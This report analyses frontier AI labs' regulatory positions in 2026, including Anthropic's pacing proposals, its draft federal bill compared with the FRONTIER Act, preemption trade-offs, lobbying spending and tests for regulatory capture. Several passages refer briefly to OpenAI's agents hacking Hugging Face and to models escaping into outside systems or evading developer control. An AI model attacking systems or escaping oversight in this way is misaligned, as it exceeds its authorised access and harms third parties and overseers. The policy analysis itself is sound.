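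Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking everyone to slow down was ahead of the others and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good objection to the second step, because if all the labs slow down together, the leader keeps its lead and saves money. The objection has less force against the first step, because evaluators who can publish embarrassing findings are a nuisance to a company about to sell shares.

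Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support, while Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

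Amodei (2026) proposes more legislation in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In June, Amodei was willing to let a strong federal law override state laws on the same subject, but he now wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that thezvi quotes and agrees with in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

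The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to improve later ones, compared with the 14 days Anthropic adopted for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR had recently found Anthropic's models to be improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI exactly doubles the pace, a lab that worked without it for 90 days would lose 45 days of its usual progress. Over a 14-day wait, it would lose 7 days. The real losses would be smaller because the lab could keep using its previous model.

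Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's newsletter, found that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real, as the newsletter accepts. But Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when its security is good enough to start. It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay had not yet held back a product release.

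thezvi doubts that the evaluators are getting everything Amodei promised, because labs have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. He also thinks a lab could satisfy a duty to write risk reports without taking the exercise seriously. Representative Casar objects from the other direction, since he wants to ban superintelligent AI and thinks slowing its development isn't enough.

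### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has mostly opposed binding rules that applied to it directly. It fought SB 1047 and supported preemption in 2025, but it signed the EU's code of practice. Hassabis has sounded more willing to accept regulation than the company's lobbyists, in his proposal for a standards body and his support for pacing. According to The Next Web, a Google DeepMind employee who signed the July petition told Business Insider that only the leading labs were in a position to ease off, and asked whether anyone thought xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

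Meta has been the most consistent opponent. It fought SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and supported preemption. Its open-weight models gave it a commercial reason to resist rules on what happens after release, but its belief in open models may also be sincere.

Musk's position is harder to classify. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have bound xAI. The company later signed only the safety chapter of the European code, and in December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Musk may think that only catastrophic risks justify regulation. He also founded xAI only in 2023, so a law that slowed the leading labs in 2024 might have helped him catch up.

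### Lobbying and political spending

Federal disclosures show rapid growth in the labs' lobbying spending. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period, and the two companies each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though much of that concerned its social networks. Companies must name the bills they lobby on but not which side they took, so the filings can't confirm that a lab privately supported what it praised in public.

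Much larger sums have gone to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It supports candidates who want a national AI framework and opposes strong safety regulation. The first opponent it named was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

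Brockman and his wife gave the committee $25 million of their own money. OpenAI can fairly say this was not a company donation, but the gift is awkward for a company that lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported. In September 2026 Brockman dropped plans for another $25 million. Common Dreams' *Stand With the People* quotes an internal message in which he wrote that the committee "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for its staff. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) also reports this explanation. His explanation shows that the donations had become embarrassing, but not that he had changed his mind about regulation.

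Anthropic funded the other side, announcing in February 2026 a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so the gift equaled roughly half a day's sales. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the group later started a campaign to win over Republicans, who controlled both Congress and the White House.

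The two groups also put a combined $52.6 million into safe seats, often in contests within one party, according to a *New York Times* finding reported by Common Dreams. The four largest AI super PACs spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans, and the candidates they backed almost always won. Some of this money was used to defeat opponents, but some went to front-runners who would soon be making decisions about AI. Such allies would be useful to a company whether it wanted strong safety laws or weak ones.

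Meta put $65 million into political committees for the midterm elections. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reports that it took back $25 million, with refunds of $22 million and $3 million in July and August. Meta gave no reason. The withdrawal is weak evidence that Meta had softened towards regulation, because the remaining $40 million is still twice Anthropic's announced gift.

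Leading the Future did badly in the close races in November. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite more than $2 million in support from its network. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans did badly generally, and most of them had no AI money behind them, so the results are weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation.

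### What happened before each change

The table sets the main changes beside the events that preceded them.

| Change | What had just happened | Could the lab still affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic endorses SB 53, September 2025 | Legislators had removed the audit requirement | Yes, the final vote was days away |
| OpenAI speaks well of SB 53, September 2025 | Newsom had signed it | No |
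| Anthropic asks for a power to block models, June 2026 | Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws | Yes, Congress had not created such a power |
| OpenAI asks for a tougher SB 53, August 2026 | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face | Yes, but the session was nearly over |
| OpenAI calls for mandatory federal rules, September 2026 | The same attack, and a new model with critical cyber abilities | Yes, but it endorsed no particular federal bill |
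| Anthropic proposes a 60-to-90-day wait, November 2026 | Democrats had won control of Congress, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public | Yes, the new Congress had not yet met |

OpenAI's changes came soon after its own accidents. They could be sincere, since an attack by a company's own model is a good reason to worry about models, but a company trying to repair its reputation would do the same. According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained in the *Guardian* that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

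Anthropic moved earlier, asking for a blocking power before it had any comparable public accident of its own. Public pressure may do more to explain Amodei's September essay. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and Infobae argues that Amodei repeated his diagnosis almost point by point. But the Hugging Face attack also prompted the essay, and it would have given Amodei a reason to write even if Coxon had stayed.

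A more cynical explanation of the November proposals is that the labs feared harsher rules from the newly elected Congress. Democrats will control it from January 2027, and some of them, including Casar, want to ban the most advanced AI. Philip Morris supported regulation partly because it expected worse terms from a later Congress, and a lab could likewise offer a 90-day wait in the hope of avoiding a ban. This explanation can't account for Anthropic's request for a blocking power in June, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House was hostile to the company. It fits OpenAI somewhat better, since Lehane said in August that he expected a national law early in 2027, after the new Congress arrived.

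## Anthropic's draft federal bill beside the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. Several safety advocates attacked it as too weak, and Sacks as too broad. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework.

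Critics mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the discussion draft the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would override less state law, but with no end date.

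| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the Commerce Department |
| Agency rules | Minimum standards for safety frameworks, reviewed every year | Almost none |
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| State laws it overrides | Disclosure, audits and incident reporting | The same, and apparently state orders suspending a model |

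### Which companies the bills reach

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, however small the company. A developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit if, over the past three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Only companies in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, need a licensed evaluator.

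This would cover some labs that California exempts from its main duties. A lab with $20 million in annual revenue and $400 million in annual AI spending would reach the middle tier, though its revenue is far below California's $500 million threshold. The sponsors' announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, argues that tying the duties to spending spares smaller innovators, and it does spare them the audits. But officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

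InfoCom reports that Sacks complained the lower compute threshold in Anthropic's draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. The June framework exempts most startups through a second test based on AI revenue or research spending, so his objection would hold only if a bill dropped that test.

### Evaluators and the rules they apply

Under both bills, the big labs would choose and pay their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators only after they showed the Commerce Department that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have poor safeguards. It would report to the lab and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Anthropic's draft forbids tying an evaluator's pay to its findings but doesn't require a licence.

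Bullock considers licensing the bare minimum, because auditors would otherwise compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Bullock also credits Anthropic with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, in comments that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic's draft specifies that auditors work at a lab on a continuing basis and gives them better access to information.

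The usual objection to licensing is that there may be too few licensed evaluators. amuseonx suggests letting a lab that changes evaluators carry over valid evidence, so that it needn't repeat a year of work. The FRONTIER Act delays the duty until a year after Commerce licenses the first evaluator with room for a client, though one evaluator could hardly serve five labs. A shortage would mainly inconvenience the leading labs, since smaller ones don't need a licensed evaluator. But smaller labs would suffer too if the leading labs' evaluations took up the experts they need for their yearly audits.

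The FRONTIER Act also gives a new Commerce official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those minimums would stop a lab from passing its audit by promising very little. Bullock describes rulemaking as "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft.

The standard that the FRONTIER Act sets for evaluators is surprisingly loose, though. It treats a risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. A lab that expected $60 billion of benefits from a model could defend a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected harm would be

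0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion.

The calculation would weigh patients who gained from a new drug against people who died in a pandemic. Officials could use the minimum requirements to demand better safeguards, but the bill doesn't require them to reject such a gamble.

### Who can stop a model

Both bills let the government act before any harm occurs if there is a risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures.

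In Anthropic's draft, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It also defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". A model that could guide a terrorist through making a virus might therefore count as an imminent risk on the day of its release, even if an attack would take a year to prepare. If Anthropic's draft means the attack itself must be close, a judge would have to leave that model on sale.

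Nathan Calvin, whose group sponsored SB 53, objects most to what Commerce would have to prove in court under Anthropic's draft. Commerce would need to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to Commerce's view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, and Calvin says the draft lists no considerations to weigh against that harm.

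Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model before any hearing, whereas under Anthropic's draft the lab could keep selling it until a judge ordered it to stop. The Act's provisional order takes effect as soon as the lab receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The lab can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, but no court can review the order during that time unless the lab claims that the law is unconstitutional. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, renewable with new findings, which the lab can challenge before a federal judge in Washington. A lab whose model earns $500 million a month would lose $750 million in sales if the model were off the market for 45 days.

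Bullock partly defends Anthropic. He points out that emergency orders and rulemaking are the powers a president could most easily abuse against an AI company he disliked, so someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit them. Anthropic had good reason to consider this risk, because the Commerce Department had forced it to shut down its best models in June.

But the FRONTIER Act would protect Anthropic from a repeat of June better than current law does. Orders under the act would expire, the Secretary would have to give reasons, and no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. So Anthropic's wish to avoid arbitrary shutdowns doesn't fully explain why its draft is so much weaker. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft also bars other agencies from suspending a model, though Anthropic says the bill leaves export controls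 and other national-security powers in place.

### Anthropic's own conditions for preemption

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Their attorneys general could also sue labs under the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

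Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas, according to Business Today. Calvin found a further provision that seems to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for such an order, which would forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, the states might win their case but be unable to enforce the order. Calvin claims the bill would leave the public less protected than it is now, and this provision makes the claim fairly convincing, at least when it comes to stopping a dangerous model.

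In June Amodei wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". The October draft doesn't seem to meet that condition. The framework covers automated AI research that makes other dangers worse, but the draft's trigger leaves it out. The framework also suggests letting an agency stop further releases by a lab that hasn't completed its evaluations, whereas the draft would allow a block only if a catastrophe is imminent. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the draft is weaker than some state laws on reporting deadlines and on models that labs use internally.

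Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended preemption on 18 October by pointing to the federal laws on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, which override some state rules. But those laws also let a federal regulator refuse permission in advance. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence to operate, and a high-risk device generally needs federal approval before sale. In exchange for preemption, Anthropic's draft offers states a lawsuit once a danger is imminent, so the comparison makes the draft look weak.

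### Preemption as a bargain

A lab that supports preemption accepts a federal rule in exchange for freedom from state rules. It saves the cost of dealing with several states and no longer has to worry about what they might pass next. The second benefit is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on any existing law.

Suppose three states have similar safety laws. The strictest costs a lab $30 million a year to obey, and paperwork costs another $2 million for each government the lab reports to. There is a 30% chance that one of the states will replace its law with one costing $200 million. Congress is considering a federal rule that costs $60 million plus paperwork. It could make the rule a ceiling, which overrides all state laws on the subject, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones. Assume a lab that obeys the strictest rule also satisfies the others.

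| | No new state law (70%) | New state law (30%) | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws only | $36 million | $206 million | $87 million |
| Federal ceiling | $62 million | $62 million | $62 million |
| Federal floor | $62 million | $204 million | $105 million |

The federal rule is twice as demanding as the strictest state law now in force. A lab that cared only about money would still support it if it barred states from setting stricter rules, because the lab would expect to save $25 million a year. The lab would oppose the rule if states could go further. A lab's support for a stricter federal standard is therefore weak evidence that it wants stricter limits on itself, unless it would also let states exceed that standard.

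Replacing state laws with a federal rule clearly constrains labs more if the federal rule is stricter than anything the states were likely to pass, and less if it is weaker than the laws it replaces or the federal government won't enforce it. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed evaluators and emergency shutdowns for the biggest labs, and state attorneys general could enforce most of it if the federal government didn't. But it would stop California from responding to the next accident with a tougher audit law.

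The argument that preemption would replace a confusing patchwork of rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three states' frontier laws are already similar. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the trade group's own assumptions, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of a safety audit.

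At a debate on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Nobody would then lose a protection they have now. But if the federal law also barred states from going further, even those protections would go out of date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to even a three-year freeze on state law, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

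### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz was angry about the timing as well as the text. He expected Democrats to win at least the House in November, and thought Anthropic was using its last chance to get preemption from a Republican Congress. In the bargaining example, if the chance of the strict state law rises from 30% to 60%, the ceiling saves the lab $76 million a year instead of $25 million, so a lab would do best to secure one before the politics change. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to stop other labs. He hadn't yet read the full bill when he wrote this.

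Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, thought Anthropic's draft did too little to protect the public. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but said that a bill written after the summer's accidents should go further than the FRONTIER Act instead of retreating from it.

Cimino replied that the draft was a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices, and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He said Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds, propose requirements for evaluators, consider stricter incident reporting and work on ways to prevent evaluator shopping. He agreed that the bar for a court order shouldn't be so high that the government could never use the power, but still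 wanted courts to apply "a meaningful standard".

He also pointed out that the draft had changed since June. A court could now halt a lab's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz accepted was a big improvement. Labs would also have to report a model that broke out and got into outside systems. This second change partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall below the thresholds, since the lab would at least have to report it.

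Anthropic reportedly took a similar position in private on a Senate bill. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted labs to disclose their risks publicly, but objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The October draft is also stricter on disclosure than on enforcement. That combination would suit a company that distrusted the Trump administration, but also one that already published its risk reports and didn't want its sales interrupted.

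### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither text had become law by early December. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would turn its preemption clause into a floor, but she hadn't released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

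A federal floor would leave the courts or an agency to decide which state laws are stronger. That is easy if one law allows 72 hours to report an accident and another allows 15 days, but harder if a state makes labs publish their test results while the federal law has evaluators examine them in private. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

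Anthropic's position had moved in the same direction as Trahan's. A month after Cimino promised only to clarify the preemption clause, Amodei's November essay asked for a federal law that mainly set a floor. By the table's figures, that change would cost a lab $43 million a year, so it is better evidence of sincerity than anything in the October draft. But it came after voters had elected a Congress that was unlikely to give Anthropic a ceiling.

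Semafor reported in September that the Senate bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within days. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. They had not yet published their draft, but labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on it.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a Trump veto. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and has said he would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast.

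## Tests for telling self-binding support from self-serving support

### What a charge of capture has to prove

People who accuse a lab of regulatory capture usually point out that it would gain from the rule it supports. Two Harvard professors, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that neither a benefit nor a motive is enough. They want evidence of three things:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong
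- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Scholars have often accepted weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' views. Later writers quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They think the American case that probably comes closest to meeting their standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never admitted a new trunk airline. But they say nobody has firmly proved that pressure from the airlines caused the board's decisions.

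The standard is even harder to apply to AI. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency ignores its own statute, but it helps much less when a lab is trying to shape the statute, because there is no earlier law to compare it with. A critic would have to propose a standard, then estimate what the legislature would have passed without the lab's lobbying. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that nobody has settled how much bias counts as capture, or whether one slightly weakened rule would be enough.

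Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, where the public is still better off with the rule than with none, from strong capture, where it would be better to scrap or replace the rule. Showing that an audit law favours Anthropic is therefore not enough to show that legislators should reject it. Companies can also capture policy by weakening it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In one of their examples, federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s used preemption to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. By this definition, a lab that used a weak federal law to override stronger state laws could be as guilty of capture as one that used licensing to keep out newcomers.

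An outsider who can't prove capture can still look for signs of whether a lab is binding itself or protecting itself.

### What the rule does to the lab and its challengers

The most obvious test is whether the rule forbids something the lab does or plans to do. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois audit law as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. If that is right, the endorsements are weak evidence of what either company would sacrifice.

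But a rule can bind a lab that already complies, by stopping it from dropping the required practices later. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its voluntary safety policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the revision replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone, including on when to consider a pause. In January, a law requiring Anthropic to keep its old commitments would have seemed to place no new burden on the company, but it would have restricted what Anthropic could change in February.

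The check can also make a lab's support look more self-binding than it is, because only the lab knows its plans. A lab could say it had meant to release a model in March, accept a law that delays the release until June, and take credit for a sacrifice even though the model was never going to be ready before June.

Another test is whether the rule costs the lab more, relative to revenue, than it costs its nearest challenger. Suppose a law requires labs to spend $100 million a year on security. A lab with revenue of $40 billion already spends $80 million, so it pays another $20 million, or 0.05% of revenue. A challenger with revenue of $2 billion spends nothing on security, so it must pay the full $100 million, or 5% of revenue. Most of this gap, which could be mistaken for entrenchment, exists because the challenger had neglected its security, which the law is meant to fix. If the challenger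 had also been spending $80 million, the law would have cost it 1% of revenue.

Whether support is self-binding or self-serving can also change over time, because a fixed compute threshold comes to cover more companies. A lab could back a rule that burdens only the leaders this year, knowing that it will also burden their challengers later. Partly for this reason, Ball would rather regulate frontier companies as a whole than individual models.

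### How the lab behaves

A lab that says one thing in public and lobbies for another in private deserves less trust. Stein-Perlman's impression in *AI companies' policy advocacy* is that the companies are even more hostile to regulation in private than in public. Outsiders can rarely check what a lab says in private, and an honest lab may lobby quietly to fix a badly drafted clause. Relying on public evidence can put open labs at a disadvantage, because a lab that publishes its letters gives critics more to quote than one that lobbies by telephone. The Future of Life Institute also looks at which trade associations and coalitions a company belongs to. This helps to catch a lab that stays silent while its association opposes a bill, though members don't always agree with their association.

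Support is better evidence of self-binding when a company gives it while a bill's fate is uncertain, and better still if the company keeps supporting the bill after amendments make it stricter. Legislators usually weaken AI bills when they amend them, so it helps to compare a company's positions across states. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 only after legislators had removed the audit requirement, but it then endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires an audit every year. Anthropic apparently found audits acceptable, at least when the lab chooses the auditor. A lab may have a good reason to stop supporting a bill that becomes stricter. For example, if an amendment required labs to report every incident within an hour, staff might have to write the report while still trying to contain the incident.

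A lab that means to be bound should accept enforcement by people it doesn't choose. But a sincere lab may resist giving power to an official it has reason to fear, as Anthropic did after the Commerce Department's order in June 2026, and a cynical one may welcome an agency run by its friends. A lab can also accept one kind of oversight while escaping a tougher kind. Under Ball's proposal, a developer could opt for certification by a private body authorised by the government, and in return be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The developer would exchange juries, which it can't choose, for a certifier that it might be able to choose. Ball includes safeguards against lenient certifiers, so the scheme might work well, but a lab's support for it would be weak evidence that the lab accepts enforcement beyond its control.

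Perhaps the most revealing test is whether the lab backs measures that offset the harm to competition. A lab that wants only safety usually loses little from such measures, but one that wants to keep out rivals loses that protection. Some offsets, however, take little from either kind of lab. An exemption for university research barely affects a lab, because universities don't compete for its customers, and publicly funded evaluation saves money for the lab as well as its rivals. Support for paying evaluators through a charge proportional to revenue would be more convincing, because the largest labs would pay the most.

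### Four acts compared

The table applies these checks to two acts by each company. "Unknown" means that public evidence doesn't settle the answer.

| | OpenAI's call for licensing, 2023 | Anthropic's letters on SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI's reversal on SB 53, 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbids something the lab does or plans?** | Potentially, since an agency could refuse a licence | Little, beyond making its promises harder to break | Partly, though OpenAI had begun adding similar safeguards | Little, unless a court halts a model |
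| **Costs the lab more, relative to revenue, than its nearest challenger?** | Unknown, as there was no bill | Unknown. Fixed costs would weigh more on Anthropic than on OpenAI, but less than on newer labs | Probably not | Probably not, because audits have large fixed costs |
| **Private lobbying matches public statements?** | Unknown on licensing. OpenAI privately sought lighter rules in Europe | The letters were public. Other contacts are unknown | It lobbied against the bill in 2025. Its private lobbying in 2026 is unknown | Only partly, as the draft was milder than the public framework |
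| **Support came while the outcome was open, and survived stricter amendments?** | No bill to support, and Altman rejected prior approval in 2025 | Open, but the bill had become weaker | Open, but with little time left. Stricter amendments are untested | Open, but Anthropic reportedly resisted stronger powers in a Senate bill |
| **Accepts enforcement it can't control?** | Yes, in principle | Partly, after asking to limit penalties before harm | Yes, though California's penalties are small | Partly, through a court with a demanding standard of proof |
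| **Backs measures that offset entrenchment?** | Altman asked to spare small companies and open-source developers | The bill exempted cheaper models | Startups would stay exempt if the revenue threshold stayed | Unknown for the draft. The June framework exempted less capable models |

Counting the favourable answers would mislead, because some of them matter much more than others. OpenAI's call for licensing does well mainly because Altman described a strong agency without having to accept a particular bill. His later rejection of government approval is hard to explain whether the call was sincere or self-serving. A sincere lab would presumably want licences more as its models became more dangerous, and a lab that wanted protection would want them more as its rivals caught up. OpenAI may simply have been adapting to the politics of the day.

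Anthropic's letters are the easiest to assess because the company published what it asked for. They are less convincing as evidence of self-binding because Anthropic became more favourable to SB 1047 after amendments removed much of the bill's enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047* compared the amended bill to punishing a careless offshore driller only after an oil spill. That overstates the change, since the final bill still allowed penalties when a threat was imminent.

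OpenAI's request to toughen SB 53 would probably have bound it more than anything in the SB 1047 letters would have bound Anthropic. OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its new safeguards "require meaningful compute", so part of their cost probably rises with how much a lab trains. That somewhat weakens the complaint that the rule would protect established labs from competitors.

But on 2 June 2026 OpenAI had also published a blueprint that, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, asked Congress to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt state laws in this area. Less than three months later, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law that the federal plan might have overridden. It may have hoped that Congress would copy the stronger version.

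The October draft is the only one of the four acts in which the public saw a lab's private proposal while Congress could still act on it. The draft compares badly with what Anthropic had said in June. That could mean that Anthropic is less sincere than it seems, or that most labs would look worse if their private proposals leaked.

### A sincere monopolist and a cynical reformer

A lab could fail several of these checks because it honestly believes that fewer competitors would be safer. Suppose each frontier lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. With ten labs, the chance of at least one disaster is

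1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

With three labs, the figure is about 6%. A lab that believed these numbers might ask for a licence that few could obtain and oppose every exemption that helped a challenger, even if it did not care about its profits.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry must knowingly push policy away from the public interest to be guilty of capture, so that lab would not be guilty even if it was wrong. Its mistake would still harm the public as much as deliberate capture would. The 2% could also change, because three protected labs might become more careful once they no longer had to race, or less careful because their customers had nowhere else to go. Nearly every lab would expect to be one of the three. Legislators should ask such a lab for the same evidence they would ask of an ordinary monopolist.

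A company that cares only about money may also back a good rule. If OpenAI wanted stricter testing rules purely to repair its reputation after the attack on Hugging Face, those rules could still prevent the next attack. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was a similar case, since the limits help the ozone layer just as much whatever the company's reasons were.

### Whether lawmakers need to know the motive

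These cases suggest that lawmakers should judge the rule and ignore the company's motive for supporting it. A statute binds a company regardless of why the company supported it, and outsiders can study the text but can't observe the chief executive's motives. Legislators who consider motive can also reject a useful law because a lab likes it, or accept a bad one because its backer seems decent.

This advice is good when a bill is finished and outsiders can estimate its effects, but less useful when legislators depend on facts that only the lab knows. Suppose a lab tells a committee that a proposed test would take six months and catch nothing dangerous. The committee should probably change the test if the lab is trustworthy, but should find someone else who understands the models if the lab only wants to avoid a delay.

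Trust also matters when a law leaves decisions to the company. SB 53 lets a lab write its own safety framework, and the Illinois law lets it choose its own auditor. A cynical lab could use that freedom to do very little, so legislators who doubt a lab's motives have reason to set minimum standards or assign the auditor themselves. They can do this without settling whether the lab is sincere. A company's record of keeping promises is a better guide to how much freedom to give it than its apparent motives, since even a purely commercial company may be reliable if it has a lot to lose from being caught breaking its word.

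The public has a broader reason to care about why frontier labs support regulation. The labs make many decisions that no law covers, such as whether to delay a model that frightens their own researchers. Their support for regulation is one of the few things outsiders can observe that might help predict those decisions.

### What the scorecards measure

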